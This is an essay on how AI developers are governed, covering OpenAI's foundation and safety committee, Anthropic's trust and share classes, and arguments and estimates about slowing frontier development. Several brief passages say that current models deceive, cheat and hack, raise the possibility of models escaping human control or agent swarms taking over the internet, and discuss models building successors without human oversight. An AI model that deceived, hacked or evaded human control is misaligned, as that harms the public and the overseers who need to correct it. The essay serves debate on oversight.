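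The board also had less power than it appeared to have. No court overturned the dismissal, but Microsoft's offer meant that the staff could leave the directors in charge of a company without employees, and the board reversed its decision after five days. The reversal was understandable, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same AI under a board with no special duty to humanity.

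The crisis did not test whether directors could stop a release. Employees would have had less reason to resign over one delayed model than over losing their chief executive. But any director who considers defying a popular executive now knows that the last attempt failed.

### OpenAI after its reorganisation

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that replaced its investors' claims on limited profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them.

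The legal duty of a public benefit corporation is weak by itself. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. A person harmed by an AI model could not sue its developer under this duty.

OpenAI's stronger obligations come from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the reorganisation. In return for not opposing it, they obtained several conditions:

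- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but can only observe the corporation's board.
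- The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the corporation's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee has an unusually clear power to halt a release, and it can do so without showing that the company broke a rule. But nearly the same people sat on both boards after the reorganisation, and the conditions allow most of that overlap to continue. Directors who approve a product launch on one board are poorly placed to question it as supervisors on the other.

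The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has the expertise to question a safety test. When the Associated Press asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to say because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has forced several delays or approved every release.

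The attorneys general are harder for OpenAI to replace than its own directors are. They can also sue the company on the public's behalf, which METR and other outside evaluators cannot do. But they depend on OpenAI for most of their information, and as elected officials with many other cases, they could lose interest.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but an outside trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

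In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. None of them made their name in AI safety. The vacancy arose in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Even if hiring him was a good decision, a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Making trustees wait a year before taking such a job, as senior bank examiners must, would reduce the problem.

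*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and directors could agree on one before the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

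Critics focused on the stockholders' power to amend the trust. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required, and one critic pointed out that investors such as Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to reach it. Even if investors never used this power, trustees who knew the trust could be abolished might avoid upsetting them. Another critic thought the trustees had formal control but little practical influence. They worked part-time, had no independent staff and chose directors with little knowledge of AI safety, so they were likely to rely on the advice of the executives they were supposed to supervise.

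An Anthropic employee answered that it was "simply false" that management controlled appointments to the board. The employee said that executives could advise the trustees, but the trustees decided, and that changing this without their approval would be extremely difficult. The employee added that Anthropic consulted the trust about changes to its safety framework and sent it reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The employee saw the trust as a backstop for the mission rather than a body that ran the company day to day, and thought critics often misunderstood how boards normally work.

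Both sides had a point, because they were judging different conditions. The employee's account is good evidence that the trust had formal power and received some information. The critics doubted that part-time trustees who got most of their information from management would recognise a bad decision, or act on their doubts if they did.

### Anthropic's stock market filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October as part of its plan to list shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, describes five classes of shares:

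| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, from a single share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
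| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The co-founders vote their special share by majority. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

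This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want a quick profit, but it does not stop the founders from breaking a promise. If Anthropic's leaders decided that a safety commitment had become too expensive, public shareholders could not outvote them to keep it.

The filing largely resolves the old worry about Amazon and Google, since most of the shares such partners hold carry no general vote, but it raises another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In 2023 a popular chief executive and most of his staff defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, a similar alliance at Anthropic could win with a vote. Employees might refuse to side with the founders, and many Anthropic staff care about safety. But they also own shares, and they would have to vote against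 leaders whom most of them chose to work for.

The listing documents support the employee's claim that the trust formally controls the board, but they also limit what the trustees can do with that control. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article from just before the filing, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found one source of leverage in the company's charter, which required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain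 actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust had not been using all its power. On October 7, loops reported that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over a release. The trustees may have had good reasons to search carefully for a new director, but while the seat was empty they gave up the majority that the arrangement is supposed to guarantee.

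KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes two Anthropic board committees that will affect how independent the directors are. The safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them, and neither is an AI specialist. The other committee handles governance and board nominations. Nasdaq normally expects this committee to be independent of management, but Anthropic used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. The exemption is legal and common among companies with a controlling shareholder, but here it gives an executive a formal role in choosing the directors who supervise management.

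Shareholders can sue over the public benefit duty more easily once a company is listed. At a private Delaware company they need 2% of the shares, which in Anthropic's case would be hundreds of millions of shares, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough. Many more investors could then sue, though few would want to sue a company for putting profit ahead of the public benefit.

The trust's share does not expire, so its influence should grow after the founders leave. But if the most dangerous models arrive within the next few years, the trustees will have to deal with them while the founders still have half the votes and the loyalty of much of the staff.

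### Who could stop a profitable release

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable outside body. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. DeepMind has internal safety councils, but their members work for Google. Google's founders hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

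Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, notes that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had some information about the issue and had tried for years to raise it at annual meetings, but they could not make Mark Zuckerberg listen because he controls a majority of Meta's votes.

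A company's legal purpose is a poor safeguard if the person it is meant to restrain can remove it. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Reuters reported that SpaceX's own listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

The table shows, for each of the five developers, who could stop a profitable release if the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and whether they have ever done so.

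| Developer | Who could stop the release | Publicly known case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee directly, or the foundation by replacing directors | None |
| Anthropic | A majority of directors, whom the trust can replace | None |
| Google DeepMind | Executives and directors of Google and Alphabet | None by anyone independent of the company |
| Meta | Nobody, if Zuckerberg used his votes | None |
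| xAI | Nobody, if Musk used his control of SpaceX | None |

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest structure for making promises binding, because its safety committee can halt a model without first replacing anyone. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management than most of OpenAI's foundation directors are, but their power takes longer to use and is less direct. Either arrangement is better than relying on a single controlling shareholder to restrain himself.

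Developers have sometimes held back valuable work. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and has since delayed training its next model. OpenAI paused some of its training in September. The companies presented these as their own decisions, so the cases are evidence about their leaders' judgement but don't show whether anyone could have overruled those leaders.

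A structure may be useful even if it has no known vetoes, because executives who expect a committee to refuse a dangerous model may never ask it to approve one. But Anthropic's case is discouraging, because the bodies meant to make its promises binding did not prevent it from withdrawing one of the most important, its promise to pause even if other developers did not. If the company followed the process that its employee described, it consulted the trustees and the board approved the change. The trustees and directors may have been persuaded that pausing alone would help nobody.

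Both structures could become more credible without a change in the law. OpenAI's committee could publish the number of releases it delays or halts each year, without naming the models. Anthropic's trustees could hire their own researcher to work inside the company, as one of their critics suggested, and Anthropic could be barred from dismissing that person. The trustees could then get information about a model from someone who does not report to the executives who want to release it.

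## Should low trust slow development?

The boards and trusts that supervise AI developers have never publicly stopped a profitable release, so people who doubt that a developer is careful can't count on those bodies to protect them. Some conclude that development should slow down while the doubt remains. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. The probability of that harm depends on how careful developers are.
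3. Outsiders cannot confirm that developers are careful enough.
4. A delay would let outsiders confirm it, or let developers become more careful.

If all four are true, the case for slowing down gets stronger as trust falls. But some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown would want one even if every developer were honest, because they think nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI safely.

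### Whether the premises hold

The argument is much weaker if AI accidents turn out to be recoverable, because people can learn from accidents they survive. Amodei notes that the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In September he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. People could still rebuild after that, but not after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismisses such risks as overblown. Nobody can measure the probability, so the argument can safely assume only that an unrecoverable accident could happen.

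Amodei is the main defender of the claim that developers' care matters. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never zero. The risk of criminals misusing a model depends on the safeguards its developer builds, and the risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well staff can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Carlsmith has spent much of a year writing up the most promising safety plan he could find, and says it depends on luck or on getting AI systems to solve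 the problem themselves.

Inspections can resolve only some of the doubt about whether developers are being careful. Evaluators can check whether a company ran a test, but they can't yet determine whether a model would try to escape human control.

The claim about delay has changed most since people first proposed a pause in 2023. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a company could spend a six-month delay repairing its security or preparing a more aggressive product launch, and outsiders who couldn't tell which would not trust it any more than before.

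### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how trust in a developer affects the case for slowing it down. Suppose the leading developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. An observer who thinks it is 80% likely to be careful should put the risk at:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Slowing down gives the leader more time for safety work, which cuts its risk by a third. It also creates a 25% chance that a careless rival takes the lead. The risk becomes:

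0.75 × ⅔ × 5.6% + 0.25 × 20% = 7.8%

So slowing a trusted leader makes a catastrophe more likely. If the observer thinks the leader is only 30% likely to be careful, slowing lowers the risk from 14.6% to 12.3%. Slowing starts to raise the risk once the observer thinks the leader is more than about 56% likely to be careful.

| | Leader 80% likely to be careful | Leader 30% likely to be careful |
|---|---|---|
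| Nobody slows | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Leader slows alone and uses the time well | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Leader slows alone and wastes most of the time | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Everyone slows and uses the time well | 3.7% | 9.7% |

In the row for wasted time, slowing cuts the leader's risk by only a tenth, so slowing a distrusted leader no longer helps. This is a problem for the argument, because a careless company is the most likely to waste the time.

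The result also depends on how much more careful the leader is than the rival that would replace it. With a trusted leader, slowing alone lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of taking over is below about 11%, but with a distrusted one that chance can be as high as 47%. If the rival were just as likely to be careful as the leader, slowing would lower the risk at any level of trust, provided the leader used the time well.

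Suppose instead that Mowshowitz and Carlsmith are right, and that even a careful developer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe because it doesn't know enough. Slowing alone would then lower the risk from 16% to 13% for the trusted leader and from 18.5% to about 14% for the distrusted one. On those numbers, slowing is worthwhile whether or not people trust the developer.

The example favours slowing the companies that people have least reason to trust, but those companies are also the least likely to volunteer. Voluntary slowdowns will tend to come from more careful developers, and could make things worse if they last long enough for a careless rival to take the lead. Low trust is therefore a better argument for a slowdown that binds every company than for a voluntary one.

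### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI also delays the good it could do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives an example of how much harm caution can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

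Counting deaths gives a rough comparison of the two sides. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths and a slowdown would delay it by a year. The delay would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Slowing the distrusted leader in the example lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, slowing saves 184 million lives on average, far more than the 20 million lost to the delay. If it would kill 100 million people, slowing saves only 2.3 million on average. The lives saved equal the lives lost when a catastrophe would kill about 870 million people.

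The case for slowing therefore depends heavily on the worst outcomes, and someone who considers extinction far-fetched can reasonably reject it. Counting future generations makes the case stronger. Carlsmith thinks that even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably benefit from delaying superintelligence by a few years. Slowing may also do less harm than this calculation suggests, because slowing frontier development would leave existing models in use, and doctors and scientists have not yet found everything those models can do.

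### Halting, pacing and continuing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to agree on a complete, worldwide halt to advanced AI development and to give the companies no veto. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of MIRI's online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one company stopping alone would change little. If Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, its backers might replace him, and if OpenAI did close, another company would build the same technology.

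MIRI's researchers also distrust the companies' leaders, who in their view "don't seem like the kind of rule-abiding or honest people" one can make deals with. They base this partly on private dealings that outsiders can't check. But this distrust mainly affects who they think should take part in negotiations. They would want the halt anyway, because they think superintelligence would be fatal whichever company built it.

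The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to pause soon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development, only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

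Katja Grace made a more modest case for slowing AI development in 2022, when few people worried about AI were willing to discuss it. She had no strong view on whether anyone should do it, but thought the first guess should be "probably". She saw a double standard in people who would spend decades trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but dismissed coordination as too ambitious without examining it. She listed valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and some genetic engineering. Countries have largely avoided human cloning even though they never explicitly agreed to.

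Her examples show that restraint is possible, but AI is a harder case than most of them. No company was earning billions from human cloning when countries turned against it, and no government thought its security depended on cloning people first. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Countries have limited their spread, but only after several had built them, and with inspections that few AI developers would now accept.

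Carlsmith supports capability restraint, his term for finding ways to limit or even indefinitely halt frontier development, preferably through enforceable global rules. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it. In his view, the only good reason for a company to try is that somebody else will do it anyway. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone.

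He nevertheless left Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic on the character of its Claude models. He argues that a restraint agreement would only buy time, and that somebody has to use that time to make AI safer. A leading developer can also share evidence of danger and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. He does not think Anthropic should shut down alone now, since some rivals would continue anyway, but he thinks a time may come when it should, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so then.

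Carlsmith worries that his decision could lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should. This concern is more serious than one commenter's criticism that the essay read as a complete justification for not taking the job, which is unfair to the argument about using the time. Carlsmith is also wary of any plan that depends on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

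Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian governments build advanced AI first. He wants development to continue more slowly. In September he proposed putting embedded evaluators in every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with China while keeping American export controls. In November he added an outline for a federal law with five elements:

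1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators would check companies' safety practices.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make the wait longer.
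5. The government could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei says companies have done this in small ways for years, and that the danger is letting models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they comply with the new law.

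This plan requires less trust in developers than a voluntary promise would, since outsiders would do the testing and the government could refuse approval. It still relies on Amodei's belief that one or two extra years would be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown couldn't provide enough time. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than have officials decide when each model is safe enough.

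Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, puts the objection more bluntly by comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, and after reading the November details he revised that to 85 km/h. The comparison is fair if the edge could be a few metres away. But if drivers could see a little further each month, as Amodei believes safety researchers now can, slowing down would help even without stopping.

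### The Trump administration's opposition

President Trump thinks the United States shouldn't slow AI development. When Amodei, Altman and other technology leaders called for slower development in September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into regulation, and he wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Trump thought a "SMART PRESIDENT" was all the country needed.

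Trump and his advisers also distrust the people giving the warnings. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the danger "a hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out newcomers. He told AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they were protecting themselves against lawsuits as well as the public.

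Low trust in developers can therefore count against slowing down, because someone who thinks Amodei is dishonest may discount his warning too. Outsiders can test that suspicion by asking whom a proposed rule would hurt. A licence that required a large legal department would favour Anthropic over a start-up, as Sacks fears, but a limit on how fast the most capable models improve would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. That limit could still protect their lead by making them harder to overtake. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Many researchers with no stake in an AI company share his concerns, so the public doesn't have to rely on his word alone.

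### Trusting governments to slow AI

An enforced slowdown shifts much of the required trust from companies to governments. Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, but most also doubt that their government can regulate it. Officials could misjudge the technology, favour a company with political connections, or use their power to build their own AI while others paused. Carlsmith supports restraint but worries that it could lead to extreme concentrations of power.

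Garekar reports that in June the American government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law, since no law on AI safety applied. So a government that opposes slowing AI in general can still act quickly when it sees a specific danger. But powers this loosely defined could also let a government punish a company for defying it, and Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology only months before the ban. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with the power to block models but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

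In the worked example, making everyone slow down lowers the risk by 4.9 percentage points when people distrust the leading developer and by 1.9 points when they trust it. An enforced slowdown would be worthwhile if abuse or bad judgement by the government added less risk than the slowdown removed. People who trust the leading developer and fear their government could therefore reasonably oppose a slowdown that others should support.

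Some rules require less judgment from officials. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move much of their computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% going to capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The public would have to trust the auditor to count honestly, which is easier than trusting an official to predict whether a new model will try to deceive people. But someone would still have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

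### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the decision and that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. They include several of the company's most senior capabilities leaders, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

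Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic's researchers make training 1% more efficient each week, for example, a training run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of improvements. The model arrives later but is better than it would have been. The main lasting loss is the new model's help with research in the meantime, and existing models are nearly as helpful. Rojas notes that Amodei expected smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Research could make up only part of the delay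 to the next model's release even if the most dangerous capabilities, several generations later, arrive almost on schedule.

The estimate also measures only time. If the employees who changed jobs fix serious weaknesses in Anthropic's security, the risk could fall even though dangerous AI arrives on nearly the same day. Moving them may improve safety more than the delay does, and it probably costs the company more. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have caused the rise.

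As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of waiting periods. The table compares their results with estimates by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

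| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 126 days to superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

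The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies observe those periods throughout the time of rapid progress. All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and the group's researchers favour a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so independent estimates would help. Still, the ranking makes sense, because a company that postpones one training run continues almost all its research, while a strict cap takes away much of what the research needs. Of these measures, only the cap comes close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for.

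Other companies' delays have been even narrower. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. Such a delay protects the public from misuse for a while, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

### Who has to trust whom

A company can delay alone without trusting its rivals to delay too, but the public has to trust the company to use the time well. Outsiders also need some confidence in whoever might overtake it. In the worked example, a trusted leader should slow alone only if a careless rival has less than about an 11% chance of taking the lead. A six-week delay probably meets that test, but a year-long one might not, because the gap between American developers is so small. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not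 satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory. Anthropic could ask METR's embedded team to publish what the company set out to fix and whether it did.

In a conditional slowdown, each company promises to slow down only if the others do. This protects careful developers from losing their position, but the companies have to trust one another or an inspector. In the earlier two-company game, inspection halved the confidence a company needed in its rival before slowing made sense. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would depend on the same kind of confidence. The public also has to trust the companies not to use the condition as an excuse, because any of them can keep racing and say the others have not slowed enough.

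An enforced slowdown requires the least trust in developers, because a company would face penalties for racing whatever it believed about its rivals. But it requires the public to trust the regulator to apply the rules fairly, and the regulator to trust its inspectors. *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 employees, says the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier.

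If the United States slowed down alone, Americans would also have to trust that China would not take the lead. Amodei thinks American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, ABC News reports. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. The American lead would therefore last longer, though probably not for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

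A slowdown that long would need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. They would not have to trust each other's intentions if each could check what the other was doing, for instance by inspecting data centres. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.
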